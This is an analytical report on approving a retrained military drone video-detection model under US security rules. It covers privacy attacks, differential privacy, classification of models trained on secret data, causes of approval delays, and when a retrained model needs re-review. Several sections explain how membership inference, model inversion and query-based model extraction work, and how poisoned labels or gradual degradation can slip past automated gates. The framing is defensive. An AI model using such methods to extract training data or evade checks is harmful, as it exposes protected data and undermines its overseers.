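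Revealing whether a record was in the training data can be a serious leak in medicine, because membership of a cancer dataset reveals a diagnosis. An enemy of the drone office would already need to have the frame it was checking, so it could learn only which clips of intercepted drone video the Air Force kept for training, and that information has modest value.

Researchers usually score these attacks by AUC, as in the TrojAI tests, where random guessing scores 0.5. The attacks are weak against language models trained on each text only once. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) used LiRA, a powerful attack that needs many reference models, and the attack's AUC stayed below 0.7 for every model size. LiRA was more successful when the researchers departed from typical training, for example by repeating the data.

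Fine-tuned models leak more about their training data. The attack in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) had an average AUC of 0.826, against 0.754 for the best earlier method. An attacker may care more about how many training records the method can identify with few mistakes. On one dataset of web-style text, it found 19.8 per cent of the training records while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the other records. At those rates, if half the records tested were used in training, a flagged record has a 95 per cent chance of being a training record.

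A larger model is not necessarily safer. On a medical dataset called Asclepius, *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.74 against the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and 0.77 against the 70-billion-parameter version.

*Membership Inference Attacks Against Video Large Language Models* (2026) is the study closest to the drone office's work. It tests attacks on models that take in video and respond in text. The attacker did not see the model's internal scores and had no reference models. The best version of the attack had an AUC of 0.68 and was right 63 per cent of the time.

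Some high attack scores have little to do with what the model memorised. In *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models* (2026), an attack scored 0.938 on LibriSpeech, a collection of recorded audiobooks. But a classifier without access to the model scored 0.998 using only the sound of the recordings, because the training recordings differed from the others. A test on drone footage could go wrong in the same way if all the training clips were filmed in summer and all the others in winter, because an attack could then tell them apart by detecting snow.

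None of these studies attacked a vehicle detector. The drone model is probably more like the fine-tuned language models, because the office adapts a borrowed model and trains it on the same footage repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues' pedestrian detector went through its training pictures 290 times. The weak attack results for single-pass training therefore offer little reassurance about the drone model.

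### Extraction and reconstruction

Extraction recovers the training record itself. In 2023 Carlini and colleagues generated 175 million images with Stable Diffusion and found about a hundred near-copies of training images. With text, an attacker can type the opening of a passage and see whether the model continues it word for word. In 2025 Feder Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 42 per cent of the first Harry Potter book. They counted a passage as memorised if the model, given 50 tokens (words or parts of words), had at least an even chance of producing the next 50 exactly. The model had not memorised most of the other books they tested.

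Repetition is the most likely reason for the difference, because passages from a famous book appear all over the web. Drone video is repetitive too, since a drone circling one compound for an hour produces thousands of nearly identical frames. The office should thin these out before training, which also saves computing time.

A detector outputs only boxes and labels, so an attacker who wants a picture has to reconstruct one, a technique called model inversion. The attacker starts with random pixels, checks how confident the model is that they show a tank, and repeatedly changes them to raise that score. The result is usually a blurry composite of many tanks. A reconstruction reveals more when a label covers only one thing, as in face recognition, where each label is one person. The same would be true of a label for a prototype launcher based on pictures of a single vehicle.

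An attacker who has the model's weights can do more than one who can only send queries. Amaya and McDonald (2025) warn in *Securing Sensitive AI* that such an attacker could reconstruct training data or work out hidden properties of the sensor that took the pictures. They give no success rates, and their employer, the federal contractor ECS, sells protection against these attacks. Keeping the weights secret gives only partial protection. NIST's catalogue of attacks on machine learning (2025) describes how attackers can use queries to build a substitute that performs much like the original, and then study it.

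### Where privacy controls enter the pipeline

| Stage | Control | In the drone office | What it leaves exposed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planning | Privacy assessment | Staff list who and what appears in the footage and what harm a leak would do | Everything, until someone acts on the findings |
| Collection | Data minimisation | The office keeps only the frames it needs | The frames it keeps |
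| Preparation | Removal of identities | Engineers blur faces and number plates and delete coordinates | Landmarks that show where the drone was |
| Training | Federated learning | Each owner trains on its own footage and shares only changes to the weights | Information in those changes and in the finished model |
| Training | Confidential computing | The processor keeps the footage encrypted in memory | The finished model |
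| Training | Differential privacy | Random noise hides the effect of any single record | Patterns across many records |
| Use | Access limits | Only approved analysts can query the model, at a limited rate | Misuse by an approved analyst |

Federated learning would suit an Air Force, a Navy and a British partner that are not allowed to share footage with each other. A coordinator sends all three the current model. Each trains it on its own footage and sends back the changes to the weights, and the coordinator averages the changes and starts another round. The footage stays with its owner, but the changes can reveal some of it. *AI Data Security* (NSA and partners, 2025) therefore recommends secure multi-party computation, which can let the coordinator calculate the sum of the changes without seeing any one owner's changes.

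Confidential computing protects the footage from the people who run the cloud. Training takes place in an enclave, a part of the machine whose memory appears encrypted to everything outside it. The hardware can also sign a record of the code it loaded, so the office can check that nobody has substituted another program. The NSA recommends enclaves but warns that the use of privacy techniques in general may be limited by the computation they require.

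Access limits are easy to introduce, but NIST warns that a determined and well-funded attacker can get around query limits and alarms for suspicious queries. The limits also give no protection once somebody has copied the weights. DoD wants teams to destroy a model's weights, data and test results when they retire it, because such systems collect so much information in one place.

If the office finds that it should never have used a clip, deleting the file does not remove its influence on the model. The reliable remedy is to retrain without the clip, from the beginning or from a version saved before the clip went in. Faster methods adjust the existing weights to cancel the clip's influence, but they offer weaker guarantees. Monthly retraining lets the office apply the reliable remedy with fairly little extra work, as long as it also destroys the older models.

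### Differential privacy

Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on what anyone can learn about a single record from the finished model. A training procedure has this property if

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

D is the training set, and D′ is the same set with one record added or removed. M is the training procedure, including its random choices, so M(D) is the model it produces from D. S is any set of possible models, such as all those that identify a certain picture as a tank with more than 90 per cent confidence. Pr means probability, and e is about 2.718. ε (epsilon), or the "privacy budget", limits how much one record may change the probabilities, so a smaller ε gives stronger privacy. δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases where that limit fails. The inequality must hold for every S and every such pair of datasets, with D and D′ in either order.

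Suppose an attacker thinks the odds that the office used a particular person's record are 1 to 1. If ε = 1 and δ = 0, anything the attacker observes is at most 2.718 times as likely with the record as without it. The odds can therefore rise to at most 2.718 to 1, which is a probability of 2.718/3.718, or about 73 per cent. An attacker who starts with a 1 per cent suspicion can't get beyond 2.7 per cent. More computing power or a better method does not raise these limits.

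The definition also directly limits membership inference. With the same ε and δ, an attack that wrongly flags 1 per cent of records from outside the training set can find at most 2.7 per cent of the training records, compared with the 19.8 per cent found by the window-based attack.

At each step of training, the usual method, DP-SGD, works out separately how each picture would change the weights and shrinks any change above a fixed size. It then adds the changes together, with enough random noise to hide any one picture's contribution. Accuracy tends to fall most for rare vehicles, because the noise hides a few dozen pictures of a launcher more easily than 10,000 pictures of cars.

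Privacy losses accumulate with retraining. If a frame is used to train a new model every month for three years, each with ε = 1, the simplest accounting gives a total ε of 36. More careful accounting gives a lower total, but even at ε = 5, an attacker who starts with even odds could in theory become 99.3 per cent confident that the frame was in the training set. An office that wants a meaningful guarantee has to limit the total ε across the whole series of models.

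Organisations often choose a large ε to preserve accuracy. NIST cites the 2020 US census, which used 19.61. In theory, that value could let an attacker who starts with even odds of guessing whether a record is in the data become virtually certain. Real attacks usually fall well short of this theoretical limit, so NIST recommends measuring leakage as well. Testers can insert canaries, which are artificial records that are easy to recognise, into the training data and measure how strongly the model reveals them.

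### The cost in accuracy

How much accuracy a model loses to privacy noise depends on how much of its training needs protection. In 2022 Google DeepMind trained an image classifier on a huge collection of Google's own pictures without privacy noise, then fine-tuned it on ImageNet with noise set to give ε = 8. It reached 86.7 per cent accuracy, 4.3 percentage points below the best non-private model of the time.

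Protecting the whole of training reduces a model's performance far more. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model trained from scratch with ε = 2. Google prompted it with the openings of training passages and detected no memorisation. But it correctly answered only about 11 per cent of the questions in the TriviaQA general-knowledge test, against about 40 per cent for the ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size. The two models differ in other ways too, so the noise added during training may not account for the whole gap. Google described VaultGemma's overall usefulness as comparable to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier.

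The drone office could lose less accuracy by starting with a model trained on public pictures and adding noise only when it fine-tunes on its own footage. It would still have to measure the loss itself, since an ImageNet score is a poor guide to how well a model recognises small vehicles seen from above. It should count missed vehicles by type, because average accuracy could drop only slightly even if the model no longer recognised a launcher.

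### Secrets spread across many records

A military secret is often a pattern that no single frame of imagery reveals. Under US Executive Order 13526, officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal a sensitive connection that the separate items do not.

Differential privacy gives little protection to a secret that appears in many records. If changing one record can multiply the probability of training any given model by at most e^ε, changing k records can multiply it by up to e^(kε). With ε = 1 for each frame, a border post that appears in 200 frames has an effective ε of 200, which gives no meaningful protection.

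Differential privacy is meant to let a model learn whatever many records have in common. Otherwise the drone model could not learn what a tank looks like. If 3,000 frames show a new enemy launcher, removing one makes almost no difference, and the model will still learn to recognise the launcher. Anyone who can test the model on a picture of the launcher may then discover that the Air Force has studied it. Google similarly warned that VaultGemma can still supply a fact that appears in many training passages.

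NIST also cites several studies in which differential privacy failed to stop property inference, where an attacker tries to learn features of a group of records, such as the share of footage from deserts. The office could treat a whole flight as one record, so that the noise hides every frame from that flight, but this would reduce accuracy further. The noise still could not hide something true of the whole dataset, such as the camera's resolution.

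The Pentagon has known about aggregation in language models since at least 2024. That year Navy Captain M. Xavier Lugo, who led its task force on generative AI, described how separate pieces of information could together show where a unit would be and when, according to DefenseScoop's *CDAO developing ‘classification guide’ for large language models* (2024). Maintenance manuals could have the same effect. Lugo's team was writing a classification guide for these models, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon ever issued it. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* (2024) also raises the problem of aggregation, even though the Army model it describes used only public documents.

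In its 2025 tailoring guide, DoD asks teams to consider aggregation in their data security plans and to discuss it with classification authorities and data owners. It also recommends output reviews, which can lead the AO to put a system in a higher category. These reviews cover what the system produces in normal use, so the office should also ask what an enemy could learn by deliberately probing the model.

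Automation could make aggregation harder to control. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a pilot of an AI-aided system for classification decisions in October 2026, to reduce errors and overclassification. Faster release could give an adversary more harmless-looking fragments to piece together, and a system that checks each document separately would miss what they reveal in combination.

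### Does a model inherit its data's classification?

Amaya and McDonald argue that a trained model can reveal its training data. By default, they would keep a model trained on Secret pictures at Secret permanently. They would allow a lower classification only in rare, mission-critical cases, after the owner has identified exactly what makes the data sensitive, shown that the model no longer reveals it, and tested that result by having the model attacked. *Can we trust machine learned models to keep our secrets*, by the British defence contractor Roke, also concludes that models can't be relied on to keep their training data secret.

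*Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) sets out a stricter rule for fine-tuned models: only people allowed to see every document in the training set can use the model. It is stricter because two people with the same clearance may have permission to see different files. If the drone office added one restricted clip to its training footage, every analyst without access to that clip would lose access to the model. The rule prevents a model from leaking a document to someone who isn't allowed to read it. It does not solve aggregation, because a user might have permission to see each item separately but not the conclusion the items support together.

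The opposite approach is to train on restricted data and limit what the model outputs. *DOMBA* (2024) divides the documents into two groups by access level, trains a model on each, and combines the models so that the result favours words to which both assign a high probability. A secret found in only one group should then rarely appear in the output. This also suppresses useful facts that only one group contains, and the protection fails if the same secret is in both groups. Whoever divides the documents must therefore know where the secrets are, which is difficult when a secret is a pattern nobody has noticed.

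US policy does not settle how to classify a model trained on classified information. NSA and its partners advise that an AI system's output should generally have the same classification as its input, but this advice does not cover the model's weights. In March 2026 the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which oversees the government's classification system, banned staff from entering classified or controlled unclassified information into AI systems on networks not approved for it. ISOO (2026) told agencies to bring their security and classification staff together to decide which systems may hold such information, but gave no rule for classifying a model trained on it.

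The Pentagon will need such a rule if it goes ahead with plans to train commercial models on classified data. According to Engadget's *Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data*, the Pentagon would train copies of the models in a secure data centre and remain the only owner of the data. Staff from the AI companies would see classified material only in rare cases and with a clearance. If the copies inherit the data's classification, the companies can't use what the copies learned to improve their public products. The copies could still reveal data to the wrong people inside the Pentagon, because a Secret clearance does not entitle its holder to every Secret document.

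Inheritance causes the drone office few problems while the model stays in the IL5 cloud, since the analysts there are already allowed to see the footage. It becomes a bigger problem if the model has to run on the drone, because an enemy who recovers the wreck may get the weights and can study them indefinitely, with no query limits or alarms. Encrypting the weights and having the drone erase the key when it loses contact would help, but the key has to be on board while the model is running. The office should therefore decide before training which footage it could accept an enemy learning about, and train the drone's version of the model on that footage alone.

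## What causes the delay, and does speed cost security?

The drone office could now give its AO scan results, signed training records, backdoor tests and measurements of what the model leaks. Each adds work to a process that almost everyone involved calls slow, but they disagree about why. Supporters of cATO mostly blame having to gather evidence by hand. Those who want to replace the gate blame long lists of controls and a shortage of officials who can judge them. People who would keep the existing rules can argue that assessors are new to AI and will speed up with better guidance. Data on how long each step takes would settle much of this disagreement, but hardly any exists.

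### What people know about approval times

Carroll searched public and internal government repositories for baseline data on ATO times and found none, either for the whole process or for any single step. The parties also measure the time from different starting points. Programme managers count from the contract award, contractors from the day they receive clear requirements, and AOs from the day a complete package reaches their queue. The same approval could take two years by the programme manager's count and two months by the AO's.

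The most detailed evidence comes from the Naval Postgraduate School, where students interviewed 17 people in autumn 2024, mostly from the Air Force, with a few from the Navy. The students mapped the process and asked the interviewees to check the map. *Unpacking the Authority to Operate (ATO) Process* (Porchia and Finkenstadt, 2025) gives an expected time of 6 to 18 months, with some cases reaching 24.

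Wilson's *Unpacking the Authority to Operate (ATO) Process*, a presentation of the same study, breaks the time down further. Before the AO decides, a programme has to produce 11 documents, each adding one to three weeks on average. Each document needs repeated approvals and coordination between at least nine agencies. The AO's final approval should then take one to five days, although a surge in applications has caused backlogs in the Air Force.

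These figures are not quite consistent. Eleven documents in sequence would take 11 to 33 weeks, but Wilson gives three weeks to six months for that whole phase, so some programmes must work on several documents at once or need fewer of them. Six months of paperwork plus five days for a decision also leaves about a year of an 18-month approval unexplained. Queues and rejected documents may account for that year, but the interviews don't show how much time each takes.

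Carroll also reports an internal survey by a cybersecurity firm that has carried out RMF assessments for several federal organisations since 2016. The firm's 20 projects took up to 36 months. More than half lost time waiting for log-ins or access to government portals, and the survey lists unclear or inaccessible AO expectations as one cause of delay in the projects that ran past a year. Twenty projects from one firm are not a representative sample, and the firm has a reason to attribute delays to its customers rather than to its own work.

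The most frequently quoted figures have the least evidence behind them. *Continuous Authorization to Operate (cATO) Implementation Playbook*, written by an ATARC working group of officials and technology vendors, gives a range of 6 to 36 months and a cost that sometimes exceeds $1.5 million per system. The group describes no method or sample for either figure, and some of its members work for companies that sell security or compliance software. *Department of Defense Seeks Speedy Software Development for Maximum Readiness* (2025), an article in the trade magazine FedTech, repeats both figures and quotes Dave Raley of Operation StormBreaker on the waste they imply. Raley belongs to the working group and shared experiences with Carroll, so these sources are less independent than they appear.

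The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, has done more to explain the delays. In 2021 it found that three of the five weapon programmes it reviewed had no cybersecurity requirements in their contracts at award. Contractors told the auditors that phrases such as "comply with the RMF" didn't tell them what the government wanted. For a 2024 audit of FedRAMP, agencies told the GAO that cloud companies often submitted incomplete documents. Some had declined to sponsor cloud services they wanted because they would have had to pay for extra staff.

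The evidence suggests that most of the authorisation time passes before the AO makes a decision. Carroll argues that, for a first ATO, the early steps up to the selection of controls take a disproportionate share. This claim is plausible but rests on practitioners' accounts, and Carroll calls the resulting timeline illustrative.

### A drone swarm looks for approval

Carroll uses an invented case to show how the delays build up. A programme manager at the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the military, wants to field an AI-enabled drone swarm with Air Force, Army and Navy units. The swarm uses raw intelligence data, so it needs approval from an intelligence AO as well as a military one.

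The manager first has to find an AO. The Department of the Air Force alone has had more than two dozen, and there is no central directory. The manager could approach the Air Force's AO for aircraft, the Army's for security forces, the Navy's for research, or DISA. Finding one with the right authority and some free time takes months of asking around, and at least one Defense Innovation Unit programme faced a backlog of more than a year. Managers therefore shop around for AOs, which draws them towards officials with a reputation for asking few questions.

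Next, the manager has to learn what the AOs want. Their instructions are on separate portals, and getting access takes weeks or months. One AO wants fixed templates, uploaded by hand. Another wants a connection to its own monitoring service and sends assessors to read the code. The contractor's unclassified development environment also needs its own ATO, and there is no clear guidance on whether to categorise it as a national security system. The manager chooses IL5 to be safe and accepts the extra work.

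The manager offers to put the most important controls in place first, but the authorising official wants all of the several hundred controls at once. The official fears that the programme will stop improving security once it has its authority to operate. The contractor could generate much of the evidence automatically, but it writes static documents because the assessor probably won't know the tools. These documents may be out of date by the time anyone reads them.

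The assessor has one or two weeks for the review and has never worked with AI. Some of the documents on the assessor's list make no sense for a model, so engineers spend weeks explaining and rewriting. A month later the assessment is complete, and the package joins the queue of an AO who may be responsible for hundreds of systems with a handful of staff. After some months the AO sends it back because it lacks a document that nobody had told the manager about. The swarm eventually gets an ATO for one year, because its funding is guaranteed for only that long.

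In this story, unfamiliarity with AI adds about a month of delay, while the search for an AO, the portals and the queue each add more. An ordinary logistics program would have faced most of the same delay. If the story is typical, teaching assessors about AI would improve the quality of their reviews more than their speed. The causes also reinforce each other. The contractor gathers evidence by hand partly because the assessor can't read automated evidence, so buying the contractor better tools would achieve little by itself.

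The lack of staff training affects more than AI projects. Porchia and Finkenstadt's interviewees had received little formal instruction in the ATO process, and most people discovered their mistakes only at final approval.

### Who gains from waiting

The parties behave sensibly, given what each has to answer for. The table summarises Carroll's account of their incentives.

| Party | What matters most to it | How this slows approval |
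| --- | --- | --- |
| Authorising official | Avoiding a breach | Asking for another document is safer than signing |
| Programme manager | Delivering visible capability on time and within budget | Security work looks like a cost until the AO demands it |
| Contractor | Delivering the features in the contract | It resists expensive redesigns and reliance on outside services |
| Shared IT service | Stability and standard products | It puts established, well-funded programmes first |
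| User | Software that works every day | Restrictions that slow the software seem worse than a possible attack |

Software teams tend to blame the cause in the first row. DoD CIO's *The State of DevSecOps* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than 75 people in software and test organisations, reports a common complaint that AOs are "biased to caution". One interviewee pointed out that an AO doesn't suffer if an application never arrives. But the interviewees were mostly people waiting for approval. An AO could reply that refusing an ATO is their only real power over a programme that would rather spend its money on features, and that federal law requires them to prevent breaches, not to deliver software.

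### Why one service rejects another's approval

Under reciprocity, the swarm should not need a second review. In Carroll's story, the Army's authorising official (AO) agrees to look at the Air Force package, but struggles with its format, cares about different controls and prefers another way of testing them, and so declines to issue an authorisation to operate (ATO). The manager could appeal to the Pentagon's chief information officer, but the troops need the swarm, so the manager builds a new package for the Army instead. The intelligence AO then wants a third package.

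Accepting the Air Force's work would have saved the manager months, but the Army AO much less time. The Army AO would have had to find out how the two units' uses differed, then take responsibility for risks that somebody else had assessed. The Air Force AO has little to gain either, because sharing a package means approving access and answering questions about it. Programmes often can't tell that a reusable package exists, since they can't search each other's repositories.

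Culture adds to the delay. Nicolas Chaillan, the Air Force's former chief software officer, complained to FedTech that teams from different agencies were "refusing to partner, everyone wanting to do their own thing".

There is also a legal barrier between the military and the intelligence agencies. Military AOs get their authority from the Pentagon's chief information officer, while intelligence AOs get theirs from the chief information officer of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Neither officer can order the other's officials to accept a package, and intelligence agencies have sources to protect. A few AOs hold both kinds of authority, but an outside programme manager may have no way to find them.

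Carroll notes that the intelligence agencies' process can be faster because they have flatter organisations, a single process and shared services with steady funding. Their data are at least as sensitive as the military's, which suggests that the number of different rulebooks causes more delay than their strictness.

Some refusals are justified. A swarm that is safe on a guarded air base may not be safe in an Army unit near the front. Nobody has counted how many refusals have a reason like this and how many are due to formatting.

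Auditors have found that reuse is possible but uneven. In a fiscal year 2022 audit, the DoD Office of Inspector General concluded that the Pentagon could save more money if every organisation made full use of reciprocity, partly by opening its records to the others. According to MeriTalk, two audited bodies, US Transportation Command and the Defense Health Agency, had used reciprocity, while the Defense Logistics Agency and the Defense Human Resources Activity had not. In 2023, GAO found that the Pentagon had only partly carried out a recommendation to create a department-wide process.

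The Department of Defense's *Resolving Risk Management Framework and Cybersecurity Reciprocity Issues* (2024), a memo from the deputy defence secretary, made reciprocity the default "except when cybersecurity risk is too great" and sent unresolved disputes to the chief information officer. But authorising officials still judge whether the risk is too great, as they did before. Ten months later, the DoD CIO reported that one cross-service approval had taken several months, though that case may predate the memo. Instruction 8430.01, the latest attempt to promote reciprocity, is too recent to judge.

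### "ATO in a day" and earlier reforms

Claims of very fast approval are mostly true, but they usually leave out the time spent on earlier preparation. Carroll found that nearly every claim of an "ATO in a day", a 90-day authorisation or a continuous one came from a programme that already had an automated pipeline, a working relationship with an AO and, often, an authorised platform to build on. StormBreaker's 15-minute releases are an example. The drone office could approach such speeds after joining a platform, but a company with new hardware and no government customers could not.

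The figures are also not always supported by the sources cited for them. Porchia and Finkenstadt write that the Air Force's Fast Track scheme, which began in 2019, cut approval to as little as five weeks, but they cite a 2018 article from a civilian agency, the General Services Administration, about its own process.

Congress and the Pentagon have been trying to speed up approvals, or make them more useful, for more than a decade.

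| Date | Reform | What it left unsolved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2014 | Continuous monitoring becomes a formal requirement | Too few staff and tools to do it |
| 2018–19 | The Air Force's Kessel Run software unit starts continuous authorisation; Fast Track follows | Finding an AO and learning the requirements |
| 2021 defence act | Software tenders must include security criteria | AOs' expectations remain hard to discover |
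| 2023 defence act | Agencies should presume that another agency's FedRAMP assessment is adequate | Classified systems |
| 2025 defence act | The Pentagon must write a policy making officials accept security analysis from other military organisations | Intelligence agencies |
| 2026 defence act, section 1521 | Deadlines, appeals, written reasons for delay and reports to Congress twice a year | Intelligence agencies |

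Most of these reforms sped up the later steps, which helps programmes that have already reached them. Carroll doubts that even the 2025 Construct will do much for newcomers. The Army's Project Gatekeeper reaches vendors before they have a contract, but it doesn't find them an AO.

Section 1521 is the first reform to make officials face consequences for the delays they cause. Its effect will depend on when the deadline period begins. If it begins when a complete package arrives, an AO who is short of time can keep finding the package incomplete. An AO could also meet the deadline by refusing more often. The twice-yearly reports to Congress must cover denials, so they could reveal a rise in refusals, and they might eventually provide the baseline that Carroll couldn't find.

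### How delay leaves flaws open

Slow approval can weaken security even if the review is good. ATARC says programmes often freeze updates and patches during an assessment so that the documents still match the system, with exceptions only for critical flaws. It also recommends an alert when the average time to patch a high-risk flaw exceeds 30 days. In a six-month freeze, a high-risk flaw not rated critical could go unpatched for up to six times that long.

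Old flaws are dangerous. In 2017, attackers stole data on about 147 million people from the credit agency Equifax through a flaw for which a fix had been available for two months. Delay can also keep out better defences. An Amazon Web Services employee told Carroll that the ATO process makes the company slower to bring more secure designs to its government clouds, though Amazon has an interest in quicker approvals.

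The average number of known flaws open in the drone office's software equals the number discovered each month multiplied by the average number of months each stays open. Suppose researchers discover two a month and the office prepares a release every month. A flaw then waits an average of half a month for the next release, plus the time approval takes. If approval takes six months, the software has an average of 2 × 6.5 = 13 known flaws open. If approval takes a day, it has about one.

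But suppose the slow review catches one hidden flaw per release that the automated checks miss, and that each hidden flaw takes a year to find and repair. Fast approval then leaves 12 hidden flaws open on average, which cancels the gain. Both rates are invented, and the two kinds of flaw aren't equally dangerous. Any criminal can look up a published flaw, while a hidden one may be known to nobody, or only to the enemy who planted it. Whether faster approval reduces security depends on how many serious flaws human reviewers catch that a pipeline would miss, and the Pentagon has published no such figure.

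Some advocates argue that delay also kills people. Rise8, a company that helps government teams get continuous authorisation, says that late software is "literally killing people" on the battlefield and elsewhere. Carroll quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that civilians had died because of software while repairs waited for an ATO. The quotation comes from a podcast interview with Bryon Kroger, who founded Rise8, so the two claims are not independent. Kroger may well be right about that case, but the public account lacks the details needed to check it.

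### Frequent release and stability

Rise8 also cites nearly a decade of work by DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), a research group now at Google, as proof that releasing software faster does not make it less stable or secure. Each year DORA surveys software professionals about how often their teams release, how long a change takes to reach users, how often changes fail and how quickly the team recovers. Teams that release often have tended to report fewer failures and faster recovery. A plausible reason is that a small change is easier to test and undo than six months of changes released at once.

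However, the surveys show only a correlation, and teams with good engineers and plenty of money may be both faster and more careful. The pattern also has an exception in DORA's 2024 report, where the second-fastest group said that about 20 per cent of its changes failed, against 10 per cent in the next slower group. The teams report their own results, and although they are unlikely to overlook an outage, they can't report an intrusion they missed.

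The research is less relevant to retrained models than to ordinary software. It concerns how often teams release, not how carefully an outsider checks each release first. It also defines failure mostly as a change that needs urgent repair, so a vehicle detector that misses one kind of launcher without anyone noticing would count as a success.

The Pentagon's own evidence is similarly weak. The DoD CIO reports that software factories with continuous authorisation are more secure and detect supply-chain attacks faster than traditional programmes, but gives no figures. Even good figures would be hard to interpret, because the Army chose unusually mature teams for its first cATOs, and those teams would probably have had fewer flaws under any process.

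### When fast updates did harm

Installing updates quickly can spread an attack or a fault, as three incidents outside the military show. In 2020, spies inserted malicious code into the build system of the software company SolarWinds, which signed it and sent it to as many as 18,000 customers as a routine update. Customers who had put off updating were safe. In 2024, someone planted a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool that many Linux systems use. An engineer noticed it about five weeks after the first bad release, before most of the slower-moving versions of Linux had adopted it. That July, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers within hours.

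These cases support a short wait and gradual release more than a long review. A five-week wait would have been enough for XZ Utils, but the SolarWinds code went undiscovered for about nine months, so even a six-month wait could have let it through. A reviewer reading documents probably wouldn't have found it either. The drone office could install urgent repairs at once and delay routine updates for some weeks, though an attacker may disguise a malicious release as an urgent repair.

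Pentagon auditors found that AOs in the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps had not reviewed all the required documents for three commercial cloud services that already had FedRAMP and Pentagon authorisation, according to MeriTalk. The four forces might therefore have been unaware of some of the risks. Reciprocity can lead to this problem, because officials can easily assume that they don't need to read the documents for a service that is already approved. The finding also weakens the case for the ordinary process, since a programme can wait months for an AO who then doesn't read the whole file.

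### What a fair comparison would need

Nobody has published a comparison of breaches, open flaws or repair times between cATO systems and similar systems with ordinary ATOs. The DoD CIO has suggested suitable measures, including the average time to patch and the number and severity of security problems, but doesn't require organisations to report how well a cATO works. The available figures on approval times don't separate AI systems from other software, so the claim that AI slows approval rests on anecdotes such as the one about the swarm.

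The Pentagon could get much better evidence fairly cheaply by admitting teams in random order if more qualified for a cATO than its assessors could handle at once. The teams still waiting would be just as mature, on average, as those admitted, and the same red team could attack both groups. The Army has only four approved platforms, so one service probably couldn't supply enough teams. The services would have to run the trial together and agree on when to start measuring time.

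## Does a changed model need a new approval?

After the initial wait for an ATO, a model that the drone office retrains every month could face a new wait every month. This depends on whether the AO sees the retrained model as part of the same system or as a significant change to it.

### What the US rule leaves open

Adding a model to an approved system usually needs no new authorisation, provided the model passes Assess Only, the lighter review for components. In its tailoring guide, DoD adds that the system should get a new authorisation if the change alters its "risk posture", meaning its overall exposure to risk. The authorising official (AO) makes the final decision. Either way, the office should scan for vulnerabilities and insecure code each time it adds a model.

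This rule is somewhat circular, because nobody knows whether a new model has changed the risk posture until somebody assesses it. The office's own staff, who want to field the model, will usually be the first to judge. DoD expects AI systems to change through new training data, added models or a new technical approach, but the main text of the guide does not say which of these changes would need a new authorisation. The retraining conditions that teams set in advance don't determine when a retrained model has to go back to the AO.

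NIST gives a general test in SP 800-37, which sets out the RMF. A change is significant if it is likely to have a substantive effect on the system's security or privacy posture. NIST's examples include a new operating system, new hardware and a change in how the system processes information. Retraining arguably fits the last example, since the April model processes every frame with different weights from March's. But even the listed changes are significant only if they are likely to have a substantive effect on the posture, so the AO still has to judge whether retraining is likely to have one.

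FedRAMP's rules, introduced in 2025, are more specific. Cloud providers can make routine changes without telling anyone, but must report "adaptive" changes afterwards and give notice before "transformative" ones. Adding a model to an approved AI service counts as adaptive if it exposes no government data to a new service. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rule for autonomous weapons, is stricter. A weapon whose operating state changes, for instance through machine learning, must be tested and evaluated again. The drone model only labels video for analysts, so the directive does not cover it.

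A change of mission is treated more strictly than a change of model because, as Carroll notes, each ATO covers a particular mission. The Army would need a new ATO to use the drone office's January model unchanged, but the office could probably replace all of the model's weights in April without needing one.

### How old the fielded model would be

Suppose the office finishes training a model on the first of each month, and each version then needs a three-month review. January's model enters service on 1 April, when April's is ready, and stays until February's replaces it on 1 May. The fielded model is therefore always three versions behind the newest. Its training footage is between three and four months old, so a model trained on footage of January snow would enter service in May.

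This assumes that assessors can run three reviews at once. If they can handle only one, and always take the newest model next, January's version stays in service until 1 July, and by June it is five versions behind. The office also throws away two of every three models it trains, because nobody has time to review them.

With automated gates that take a day, January's model enters service on 2 January, and the newest footage it was trained on is never much more than a month old. But the gates have to catch everything a reviewer would have caught. If they miss a batch of poisoned labels, the model trained on them enters service the next day. Next month's retraining won't necessarily help, because the bad labels are still in the training set.

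The trade-off depends on how much harm each problem does. As an invented example, suppose ageing makes the reviewed model miss 4 more vehicles in every 100, while a bad model that passes the gates misses 40 more. Even if the review catches every bad model, fast release misses fewer vehicles on average as long as bad models are in service less than a tenth of the time. That average makes fast release look better than it is, because an enemy would choose when to use a backdoor.

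The office could also release each model after the automated checks and do the human review afterwards. If the review finds bad labels, the office rolls back to an earlier model. By then, analysts could have used the bad model for up to three months, which may be tolerable for a tool that points out vehicles but not for one that picks targets.

Gradual decline can escape both kinds of check. Suppose a model initially finds 90 per cent of tanks and loses half a percentage point at each retraining. A gate that allows a drop of one point from the previous version would pass every new version, yet after 36 retrainings the model would find only 72 per cent. Each drop would also be hard to detect, because with 1,000 tanks in the test footage, chance alone typically shifts the score by about one point. The gate should therefore compare each new model with the last version that a person approved,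 as well as with the previous version.

### Four kinds of change

The smallest change is retraining the model on new data from the same source, which produces new weights. The aircraft, labellers, training code and architecture (the model's internal design) stay the same, as does most of the evidence in the AO's file. Only the new footage, new labels and finished weights need checking.

A new data source matters more for security, even if the model's scores barely change. If the office starts buying footage from a commercial drone company, people the office has never vetted can influence what the model learns. Combining the new footage with existing data could also move the system to a higher impact level. A new labelling contractor can also give unvetted people influence over what the model learns, even if the images stay the same.

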